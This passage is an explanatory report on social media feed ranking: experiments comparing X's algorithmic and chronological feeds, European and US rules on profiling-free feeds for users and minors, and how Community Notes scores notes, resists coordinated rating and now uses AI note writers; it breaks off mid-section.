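The 2020 study could only test the effect of removing an algorithm from people who had used it for years. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab, the default, and a chronological "Following" tab, which made it possible to test turning the algorithm on as well as off. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment that summer without the company's cooperation.

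The survey company YouGov recruited active American users, 4,965 of whom completed the study. At the start, 76 percent were using the algorithmic feed and 24 percent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They could then measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and off separately, by comparing people who switched feeds with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it.

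About 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The main results group participants by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, and so slightly understate the effect of using it.

The table shows the difference that each switch made, in percentage points:

| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
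| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only switching on had statistically significant effects. It raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching off lowered it by 0.06, a change that could have been chance. On all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch significantly changed party identification, affective polarization or well-being.

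The comparison for switching the algorithmic feed off had 3,759 people, against 1,206 for switching it on, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect. Switching off had an estimated effect of +0.02 standard deviations on the combined political measure, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a shift to the left as large as the shift to the right from switching on.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did. People who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists, and those accounts would have remained in their feeds after a return to chronological order. The researchers compared what the two groups saw, or would have seen, in the chronological feed at the end of the study. Those who had spent seven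 weeks with the algorithm had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts, a difference of 9 percentage points that had not existed before the experiment.

This would explain why switching off the algorithm had so little effect. Someone who has used it for years already follows the accounts it promoted, so a chronological feed still shows posts from those accounts.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen date order before the study were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who seek out a chronological tab may also differ in ways no survey measured, such as a desire for control. The evidence about feeds at the end of the study comes from only 599 people who agreed to run a browser extension.

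The finding about the effect's political direction applies only to X in 2023. The effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Elon Musk had owned the company for several months by then, though Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016. Another platform's algorithm might push people to the left, or in no consistent direction.

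If an algorithm works partly by changing whom people follow, an experiment that turns it off for a few months will not measure that effect. The 2020 result therefore shows that three months of date order did not change people's attitudes, but it does not show that years of algorithmic ranking had no effect on them. In experiments where people stop using a platform, they also stop seeing the accounts they follow there, and Gauthier and colleagues point out that one such experiment on Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization.

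### An option, seldom the default

X, Facebook and Instagram have offered chronological feeds, but only as an option beside the ranked one. The default matters a good deal commercially. In Twitter's holdout, a chronological feed reduced impressions by 38 percent. If all users responded that way, making it the only feed would reduce total impressions by the same share. If only 24 percent of users chose it, the total would fall by about 9 percent, though the real loss would probably differ because people who choose a chronological feed are not typical users.

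A company can reduce even that loss by making the option hard to find or keep. Facebook and Instagram switched users who picked the chronological feed back to the personalized one in the next session, or when they moved to another part of the app. This practice led to the first important court ruling on the right to a feed without profiling.

### Europe's right to a feed without profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behavior. Date order meets this requirement, but so would a list of the most popular posts in the country. The personalized version can remain the default.

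Two other articles govern how a platform presents the choice. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users easily select and change their preferred option in the part of the app where they see the feed, and Article 25 prohibits manipulative design. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains how Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used these provisions against Meta.

Bits of Freedom sued Meta in September 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election. According to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026), the group argued that public debate suffers when people cannot be sure which posts they are seeing and why. It also complained that users who chose the feed without profiling lost other functions of the app.

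On October 2 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for the group. The judges reasoned that users who open another section of the app have not decided to go back to profiling, and that having to make the same choice repeatedly leads to "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy. The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice after the app closes and to make the option directly accessible. Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million.

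Meta replied that the changes would take six to twelve months and that any order should expire after the election. It also argued that the matter belonged to the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA for large platforms, and not to national courts. Fabbri considers this argument legally unsound, because the DSA also allows private enforcement. Enforcement by national courts does pose a practical difficulty, since courts in 27 countries could order 27 different menus. But the Commission had not published detailed guidance on what an accessible choice looks like, so the Dutch court had no European standard to follow.

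The ruling came too late for the election that had made it urgent. On October 28, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the first ruling and much sooner than it had said was possible. Roughly 4 percent of users had to wait until at least mid-March because Meta was still looking for technical faults.

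Meta also withdrew the parts of its appeal that disputed the violation, though it said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), decided on March 10, therefore deals mainly with urgency and penalties. The court found that stopping a continuing violation was urgent even with no election approaching. It doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance, but refused to raise it to the €100 million that Bits of Freedom wanted.

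Bits of Freedom lost two other points. It had objected that a small downward arrow beside "For you" did not make the choice clear enough on some versions of Instagram, but the court thought most people would recognize it as a menu. The court also set aside the complaint about lost functions because the group had not attached a specific claim to it. A platform could therefore still make a chronological feed less convenient without breaching this order.

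Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's") describes months of repeated testing to check whether Meta was complying. Meta often shows different versions of a menu to different users, so the testers could not easily tell whether a difference was an experiment, a fault or a violation. By August 2026 the group had concluded that Meta now appeared to comply with all the orders. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will consider only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands.

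The Dutch judges based their decision on autonomy and the freedom to gather information, not on a claim that date order improves people's opinions, so the experiments that found no change in attitudes do not undermine it. The experiments, run in 2020, do suggest that voters who choose a chronological feed will see less incivility on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Fabbri leaves open whether many voters will choose one. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into topics including how often people switch to feeds without profiling.

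### Limits on personalized feeds for minors

New York and California go further than the EU for users under 18. Both passed laws in 2024 that prohibit platforms from showing minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. In California, the term covers any feed that recommends or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. The main exceptions are for search results, private messages, and posts or creators that the viewer has expressly asked for, so platforms can still offer minors a chronological feed of the accounts they follow.

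New York's SAFE for Kids Act takes effect on January 25, 2027. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* (2026) summarizes the rules that the state's attorney general released in July 2026. The rules apply to a platform if its monthly users spend at least 20 percent of their time there on personalized feeds over any six-month period. For example, a shopping app whose users spend 15 of every 60 minutes on a personalized video feed would exceed this threshold, but one whose users spend 5 minutes, or 8 percent, would not. The law also restricts notifications at night.

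Platforms must check users' ages, and every method they use needs a yearly certificate of accuracy. At least one method must work without a government ID. Platforms must also keep records of the checks for at least five years, which may worry adults who would rather not prove their age to read a feed.

California's SB 976 currently applies only when a company actually knows that a user is a minor. From January 1, 2027, companies will have to assess users' ages. The law also requires companies to let parents make a non-personalized feed their child's default and limit the child's time on a personalized feed. The preset limit is one hour a day.

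NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and YouTube, objects to both laws. In *New York's Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime*, NetChoice vice president Amy Bos says the state does not need to replace parents. Both laws let parents permit the feed, so parents still decide, but the laws change what happens when a parent does nothing. In its suit against California, NetChoice argued that the state may not require parental consent for access to protected speech. The California attorney general's office told Courthouse News that the law "does not regulate speech".

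The dispute is about whether a personalized feed expresses anything. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices to exclude or demote certain kinds of content as expression protected by the First Amendment. It did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of NetChoice's general challenge to the California law. It said judges would have to examine each platform's feed separately, so Meta, TikTok and Google brought their own cases.

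The companies argued that their feeds convey a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Their employees write the algorithms and set the goals, and YouTube's vice president of engineering said that the goal of its system is long-term user satisfaction. Judge Edward Davila was not persuaded. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on August 5, calls such a feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want. A platform that shows someone a series of cat videos, Davila wrote, has not decided that cats are good, whereas a platform that bans hate speech expresses a judgment about it.

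Davila's comparison to a mirror fits the individual predictions better than it fits the value function, because the company decides how much clicks, comments and survey answers should count. Facebook's 2018 change was such a judgment, and the company announced it as one. Whether such a judgment counts as speech under the First Amendment is a separate question.

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, writes that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content they seem to enjoy. Minors can still search for it or follow the people who make it, so the law makes access less convenient but doesn't prevent it. The convenience has some value, especially for a teenager with an unusual interest who doesn't know whom to follow.

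The experiments provide little evidence of how much minors will benefit. Participants in the X study were about 50 years old on average, and neither switch affected their well-being. Spending less time on social media might still improve teenagers' sleep, even if it did not improve adults' life satisfaction. The findings on followed accounts also suggest that the laws could affect new users most. A 16-year-old who switches to a chronological feed in 2027 will still follow accounts that the algorithm helped choose, while a 13-year-old who joins that year will choose accounts without the influence of a personalized feed.

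The state laws and the DSA regulate personalization, whether or not it is based on engagement. Under California's definition, a feed ranked by the predicted chance that a particular teenager would call a post worth their time is as "addictive" as one ranked by predicted clicks, because both use information about the user. A single list shown to everyone appears to fall outside the definition, whether it ranks posts by total clicks in the state or by approval from both political sides. A company that wanted to use surveys to make teenagers' feeds more worthwhile would therefore need a parent's permission, unless it did not tailor the results to each user.

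Later in August, Davila also refused to block the California provisions while the companies appeal, finding that compliance during that time would not cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). The companies then turned to the Ninth Circuit. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the state urged that court in October to uphold the restrictions, arguing that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children.

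## How Community Notes selects notes that opposing raters find helpful

Bridging gives an advantage to posts that political opponents both approve of, which a chronological feed does not. Its most prominent application is Community Notes, a program in which users of X write and rate short corrections to misleading posts. The program selects the notes that appear beneath posts, and X ranks the posts separately.

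### From a proposed note to a displayed one

Twitter began testing the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, can propose a note on any post, usually to correct an error or add missing context. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". New contributors can only rate notes until they reach a score of 5, which they earn when their ratings match the eventual verdicts (Mohammadi et al., 2026).

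X has let bots write Community Notes since July 2025, though people still rate the notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

The algorithm gives each note one of three statuses. X shows "Helpful" notes to everyone who sees the post, while "Not Helpful" and "Needs More Ratings" notes stay hidden from the general public. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that most notes never get past "Needs More Ratings", partly because there are too few volunteers to review them all. A displayed note can disappear if later ratings lower its score. X says that its staff cannot edit notes and that it takes no action against a post merely for having one.

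Birdwatch's first algorithm recommended a note if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favorable. A one-sided note could pass that test if most of its raters shared a political outlook, and so could one backed by an organized group. According to X, the current system instead requires agreement between contributors who have sometimes disagreed in the past.

### The model

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the algorithm that replaced the 84 percent rule. The authors worked at Twitter. They counted a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and later versions count "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

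Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u, the rater's intercept, measures how lenient this rater is.
- i_n, the note's intercept, measures how helpful raters find the note beyond what their leniency and viewpoints explain.
- f_u and f_n are numbers for the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product raises the prediction if both have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ.

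The software starts from a large, mostly empty table of raters and notes, with no labels for which raters are liberal or conservative. It adjusts all the numbers in its model together until the predictions come close to the actual ratings. Raters who tend to approve of the same notes end up with similar values of f_u, and a positive value can stand for either side.

Engineers call this technique matrix factorization and more often use it to personalize recommendations. A movie service would use the whole prediction, including f_u·f_n, to find movies that suit a particular user. Community Notes uses f_u·f_n to account for viewpoint and then ranks notes by i_n alone, so everyone sees the same notes.

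This invented example compares two notes, with μ = 0.2 and every i_u = 0. Nine of the ten raters are on one side (f_u = +0.8) and one is on the other (f_u = −0.8):

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note's intercept, i_n | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating by each of the nine | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Predicted rating by the one | −0.39 | 0.57 |
| Average over all ten | 0.76 | 0.71 |

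Note A has the higher average, but X would display note B because it selects notes by their intercept, which must be at least 0.40. The formula can give predictions below 0, which mean that a "not helpful" rating is very likely. With five raters on each side, the viewpoint terms would cancel and the averages would be 0.25 for A and 0.65 for B. The intercept therefore estimates how a politically balanced panel would judge a note, even if the actual raters are split nine to one.

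### Why approval from one side is not enough

The model could in principle explain a favorable rating by the note's intercept or by a shared viewpoint. To make it prefer viewpoint, Wojcik and colleagues penalized large intercepts more heavily than large viewpoint numbers. The software minimizes

Sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15·(sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03·(sum of squared viewpoints)

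where the intercepts include μ.

Suppose all the raters of a note have f_u = 0.8 and call it helpful, again with μ = 0.2 and i_u = 0. The note's intercept and viewpoint must then account for the remaining 0.8 of each rating. An intercept of 0.8 alone would do this with a penalty of 0.15 × 0.8² = 0.096, while a viewpoint of 1 alone would have a penalty of only 0.03. The exact match with the lowest penalty, 0.023, combines an intercept of about 0.19 with a viewpoint of about 0.76. Unanimous approval from one side therefore gives the note an intercept less than half the 0.40 it needs.

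Now suppose raters with f_u = −0.8 also call the note helpful. A positive f_n would lower their predicted ratings by as much as it raised the others'. Only a higher intercept can match both sets of ratings.

The cutoff for "Not Helpful" status was −0.08 in 2022. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as −0.05, with 0.40 still the minimum for display. In February 2025, X added another way for a note to become "Not Helpful" (X, 2025). This happens if at least three people on each side have rated the note, each side's average rating is 0.4 or less, and the mean of the two averages is 0.3 or less. With enough raters, a note with averages of 0.35 and 0.20 would become "Not Helpful", but one with 0.40 and 0.35 would not.

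### Later additions to the model

The 2022 version already fitted the model twice to account for raters' reputations. The first fit produced provisional verdicts. The software then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those verdicts less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes, and fitted the model again. This removed roughly half the raters. According to X's *Contributor scores*, a rating normally counts toward a rater's score only if it came before the note's first verdict, so that people can't build a reputation by copying verdicts.

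X also runs several versions of the model on different subsets of the ratings. One covers countries where the program is well established, such as the United States, and another covers those it reached recently. Each topic model uses only the ratings of notes about one subject. This could help when people who disagree about domestic politics agree about a foreign war, because a topic model can estimate their viewpoints on the war separately. X leaves the reputation filter out of the topic models because it would remove too many of their scarce ratings.

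Another check uses the reasons raters give for their ratings, one of which is that a note is incorrect. If many raters choose this reason when the model would not have predicted it, X requires a higher score for the note or blocks it. Someone who rejects a note despite sharing its viewpoint is probably objecting to something other than its politics.

To keep notes from appearing and then vanishing, X waits at least 30 minutes after a note qualifies to collect more ratings. The wait can last up to three hours if a separate model predicts that the note will lose its status. Since March 2025 that model has also considered ratings of other notes on the same post, because if raters keep saying that a post needs no note, they will probably reject a new one too.

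### The 2022 evaluation

Wojcik and colleagues tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users who were not contributors. Some respondents saw a potentially misleading tweet by itself and others saw it with a note, and both groups said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. A third group judged whether the note was helpful.

The first of the two main surveys, with 7,387 respondents in December 2021, compared several algorithms for choosing notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. Notes chosen by the 84 percent rule reduced agreement by 22 percent, the same as all the notes in the survey combined. Respondents also found the matrix factorization notes more helpful, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

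Twitter used this survey to choose the algorithm, so the 41 percent may be partly luck. A second survey, of 15,935 users in April 2022, is a fairer test because it tested new notes after Twitter had chosen the algorithm. In that survey, notes reduced agreement with misleading tweets by about 26 percent. If 40 of every 100 people would otherwise agree with a misleading tweet, about 30 would agree after seeing the note. The second survey also included notes that scored somewhat too low for display, which may explain part of the difference.

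The effect on agreement did not differ significantly between the parties, but opinions of the notes did. Although the algorithm had narrowed this gap, nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

Fewer people agreed with the tweet's claim when they saw a note, but notes had no significant effect on whether people called the tweet "accurate". The researchers suspect that some readers accept that the specific claim is false but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth. If they had asked only about accuracy, they would have concluded that the notes did not work.

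Twitter also ran an experiment that showed notes to a random share of users. Those users were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet a post with a note than users who could not see the notes. These are strong results for such short notes, but they come from the company's own staff and a small American pilot.

### One axis of disagreement

The original model gives each rater one viewpoint number. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second, but the typical error on ratings left out of the fitting fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. One number works fairly well for American politics. In *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out that a single dimension accounts for over 83 percent of the variation in votes in Congress. They also warn that a typical rater has scored fewer than 1 percent of all notes, too few to estimate several viewpoint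 numbers reliably.

The program now operates worldwide, and other countries' divisions may not resemble those in Congress. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) compared 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings with separate data on political positions in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm captures the main political divide. They criticize the intended design because a system that requires agreement across that divide will display few notes on the posts that divide people most.

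A single axis can also hide other kinds of disagreement. In a country with a large linguistic minority, most raters on both the left and the right might belong to the majority. A note that is unfair to the minority could then win approval from both sides and get a high intercept. A topic model would help only if language disputes were one of its topics and enough members of the minority rated notes.

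### Agreement and accuracy

If both sides share a misconception, the algorithm will display a false note. More often, one side dislikes an accurate note and the algorithm withholds it. *The trust consensus paradox*, from ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found that accurate, well-sourced notes on charged events often remained unpublished. R Street describes a check that holds back notes with sharply polarized early ratings, even if dozens of people have rated them.

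Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, examined such errors by simulating raters and notes, so that they knew which notes were truly helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes, though the exact share depends on how the researchers assumed people would behave. Some suppression is unsurprising, because Twitter's engineers had deliberately set the penalties to avoid displaying bad notes, even if that meant missing good ones. They feared that bad notes would damage the program's reputation.

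ISD suggests that the program would be less widely trusted if it simply displayed more notes on controversial subjects. If trust depends on not showing notes that one side finds offensive, a lower threshold for showing notes would correct more false posts but might persuade fewer of the people who believe them.

Agreement also takes time. ISD found a median delay of more than 15 hours before a note appeared. In a sample of high-engagement posts with false claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, only 10 percent received a visible note, after 46 hours on average. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that notes reduce reposts by about 50 percent if they appear within 12 hours, but by less than 10 percent after about 48. Most of the delay comes from collecting enough ratings from both sides, and X's compulsory 30-minute wait adds little. In a comment to Meta's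 Oversight Board (2025), ISD said that public criticism of the delays had led X to pilot a new scoring method in November 2025.

### Coordinated rating

People who dislike a note can organize to rate it down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and gained "Helpful" status after about three hours. The person who posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 subscribers on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note "not helpful". About a day later, the note had lost its status. It might have lost it anyway, but researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals from the same channel and one other.

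Organized raters could also try to get a poor note displayed by faking support from both sides. In *Gaming Consensus* (July 2026), Selvam and colleagues tested this on historical data from X and found that raters could push up to 10.7 percent of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

The test covered the core matrix factorization, which Meta also uses, without the protections that X and Meta have added against abuse. The share at risk in the full system is therefore probably lower than 10.7 percent. The test still found a serious weakness in the part of the algorithm meant to recognize agreement, and a group of ten is much easier to organize than a Telegram channel's whole audience. X's algorithm now includes countermeasures that Selvam and colleagues developed.

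### Reputation and the pressure to conform

X's defense against bad raters may have discouraged honest disagreement. In September 2022 the program introduced Rating Impact, the score that determines whether someone may write notes. A contributor's score rises when their rating matches the final verdict on a note and falls when it does not. Writers can also lose the right to submit notes if three of their last five are judged "Not Helpful". Alimohammadi and colleagues argue that contributors therefore have a reason to guess the verdict instead of giving their own opinion.

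The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6 percent before October 1, 2022, to 36.2 percent afterward. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between how well a note matched a rater's viewpoint and how that person rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial subjects received fewer notes than other subjects after that date, although misinformation is a particular risk on those subjects.

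A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that the policy was working, since X wanted people to reward notes that appeal to both sides. Ratings alone don't show whether a rater has become fairer or has learned to predict the outcome. Elon Musk also bought Twitter that October, which may have changed how contributors behaved. The evidence for strategic conformity is suggestive, and the rules clearly create an incentive for it.

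### Proposed successors

Alimohammadi and colleagues would judge raters by how stable their ratings are, whether or not they agree with the verdict. Their method first predicts each rating from the note, the rater's usual leniency and the match between their viewpoints. It then measures how much the rater's actual ratings vary around those predictions, and gives each person a weight of

Weight = 1/(variance of the rater's prediction errors)

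If one person's errors are typically 0.1 and another's 0.5, the variances are 0.01 and 0.25, so the first person counts 25 times as much. Someone who regularly disagrees with the majority can keep a high weight if the disagreement is consistent. On X's data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than the deployed algorithm did.

Goyal and colleagues considered weighting raters by variance and rejected the idea. A partisan who approves every note from one side and rejects every note from the other is very predictable once the model has estimated that person's viewpoint, so the partisan would get a high weight while providing no information about quality.

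They propose instead to measure each rater's sensitivity to quality, which they write as ρ (rho):

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

In the standard model, ρ is 1 for everybody. In the new one, a rater whose ratings track the quality of notes gets a high ρ, while a rater who responds only to politics gets a ρ near zero. The software estimates ρ and the model's other parameters together from the ratings.

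Suppose three people rate a note, and after subtracting leniency and viewpoint their ratings come to 0.6, 0.6 and −0.3. With equal weights and no penalties, the note's intercept is their average, 0.3, which is too low for display. If the first two raters have ρ = 1 and the third has ρ = 0.1, the best-fitting intercept is

(1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.3)) / (1² + 1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.58

and the note would appear.

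Goyal and colleagues tested their model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. For heavily rated notes, it matched the standard model's accuracy with 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings, which should shorten the delay before notes appear. When the researchers added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the scores of the targeted notes moved much less than under the standard model.

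Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so "accuracy" here means closeness to the estimate that the ratings would eventually produce. A rater gets a high ρ by tracking the quality estimates that come from everyone's ratings. If a few specialists recognize that popular notes about their subject are wrong, the model may give them less influence for saying so. Alimohammadi and colleagues want to remove a similar penalty on disagreement, but their own method risks rewarding predictable partisans.

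## What Community Notes has achieved, and who has adopted it

In Twitter's own experiment, adding a note to a post made users less likely to like or retweet it. X now publishes Community Notes' notes and ratings, so outside researchers can study how the program works at full scale. Software now writes most of the notes that X displays. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar programs.

### What a note does to a post

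Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the program at X, cite two of the main studies in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that notes reduced spread by an average of 62 percent. X doesn't display notes at random, so both results depend on an estimate of how the posts would have spread without notes. Both reductions are larger than the 25 to 34 percent in Twitter's experiment, perhaps because preventing one repost also prevents those that would have followed from it.

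Notes reduced further reposts by 55 percent for right-leaning posts and 42 percent for left-leaning posts, according to Slaughter and colleagues. Very late notes may draw attention to old posts. When a note took more than 47 hours to appear, views over the next two days grew 14 percent more than expected, and replies 27 percent more.

Notes also make the replies to misleading posts angrier. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) reports this effect from an analysis of 2.1 million replies to 1,281 posts. Some of the anger may be aimed at the author for posting something false, so it does not necessarily mean the correction failed.

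Chuai and colleagues tested whether notes lead authors to delete their posts by comparing posts whose notes scored just above and just below 0.40, the score a note needs to be displayed. Posts with notes scoring 0.39 and 0.41 are probably much alike, so a jump in deletions at the threshold is likely to be an effect of displaying the note. The odds of deletion were 103 percent higher for posts with a displayed note. If authors would otherwise have deleted 10 percent of such posts, this would raise the share to about 18 percent.

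### The effect on total spread

The 46 percent reduction applies only to reposts made after the note appears. Over a post's whole life,

Reduction in total reposts = share of reposts still to come × reduction in those reposts

If a post already has three-quarters of the reposts it would otherwise get, a 46 percent fall in the rest lowers the total by 11.5 percent. A later note has fewer reposts left to prevent, and it also prevents a smaller share of them. For example, a note that arrives when 60 percent of the reposts are still to come, and halves them, would lower the total by 30 percent. A note that arrives when 10 percent are still to come, and prevents a tenth of those, would lower it by only 1 percent.

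This may explain results that seem to conflict. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* that the researchers who reported a reduction of about 60 percent later found no effect of notes on engagement with misinformation. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, quotes research according to which notes "might be too slow" to reduce engagement in the early and most viral stage.

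### How many notes appear, and when

From January 2021 to January 2025, only 8.3 percent of proposed notes on X earned "Helpful" status, with an average delay of 26 hours, according to a study that the Oversight Board cites. Another 87.7 percent still had no verdict. A different analysis found that notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the original post. ISD's median was only about 15 hours, possibly because a few very slow notes can raise an average much more than a median.

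Recent figures are similar for coverage and look better for speed. The R Street Institute found that between September 2025 and March 2026, X displayed 8.9 percent of the notes that people wrote, and that the median time from writing a note to a verdict, among notes that received one, was about six hours. But that figure excludes the time before anyone noticed the post.

In one study, 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it. Coverage can be especially poor in a crisis. During the 2024 riots that followed a stabbing in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that had spread false information published 1,060 posts. X displayed a note on one of those posts, though not all of them were necessarily false. The accounts drew more than 430 million views.

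X's team defends the low rate. In the interview *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues), Baxter says that many proposed notes are not accurate or well written. Coleman, who leads the program, adds that even a correct note may reduce trust in the system if readers find it unfair.

A minority of contributors write most of the notes. About 1.4 million people had enrolled on X by March 2026, and they wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. The Oversight Board cites a finding that the share of authors who stay active is falling, perhaps because most never see their notes displayed. In June 2026 only 3.5 percent of active human writers qualified as "top writers". To qualify, a person must have at least ten more notes rated "Helpful" than "Not Helpful", and that difference must equal at least 4 percent of all the notes they have written.

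### Accuracy, trust and sources

The notes that X displays appear to be accurate, at least on medical subjects. Allen and colleagues (2024), whom Miller and colleagues cite, examined notes about COVID-19 and vaccines and judged 97 percent entirely accurate. The rate may be lower for breaking news, where note writers have less published research to rely on.

In an experiment by Drolsbach and colleagues (2024), which Borenstein and colleagues summarize, participants recognized misleading posts more accurately when they saw notes, and trusted notes more than simple warning labels such as "Checked by fact-checkers". This held across political views. But the notes explained what was wrong and the labels did not, so the experiment shows that people value explanations. It does not show that they would trust a volunteer over a professional who gave the same explanation.

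Volunteers often rely on professional fact-checkers for evidence. Miller and colleagues, summarizing research by Borenstein and colleagues, report that notes on misleading claims that others had already documented were twice as likely to cite a fact-checking source as another kind of source. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore weaken the notes that replace them.

In the United States, Community Notes contributors tend to write notes on their political opponents' posts and to rate notes by their own side as helpful. The scoring formula can withhold a one-sided note, but a post gets no note unless someone chooses to write one. If one side has more active writers, its opponents' posts will probably receive more proposed notes, whichever side posts more falsehoods.

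Researchers and X also disagree about which subjects the notes cover. Coleman says most concern polarizing political topics. Research submitted to the Oversight Board found that roughly half were on "soft news", such as culture and lifestyle. The research finding is at least based on a count, though any such count depends on how researchers define a political subject.

### Notes written by AI

X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025. AI writers produced 93 notes that month and 8,109 in February 2026. Early on, eight accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, compared with about half by May 2026.

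X itself runs one of these writers, called "Community Writer". Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it produced 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones. It works on posts that users have flagged, for instance by requesting a note or asking the chatbot Grok whether a claim is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, two others draft notes, and further models filter out drafts that seem unlikely to succeed. After submission, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that appear to be failing.

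Over four weeks, the broadest list that X supplies to AI writers contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer selected 116,649 of them, drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981. X displayed its notes on 946 of those posts. This selectivity saves volunteers' time. The writer's notes made up 52 percent of all displayed notes but received only 22 percent of all ratings.

By September 2026, X was displaying 86 percent more notes a day than before AI writers began contributing. The AI notes seem to have added to human work so far, since the number of notes written by people stayed roughly stable through March 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42 percent had no note proposed by a person, and 30 percent had none proposed by an AI.

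The rating form tells people when an AI wrote a note. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested how they judge such notes by running their own AI writer for three months. They collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes on the same set of posts. Their results differ from those of the R Street Institute, which compared all AI and human notes over seven months:

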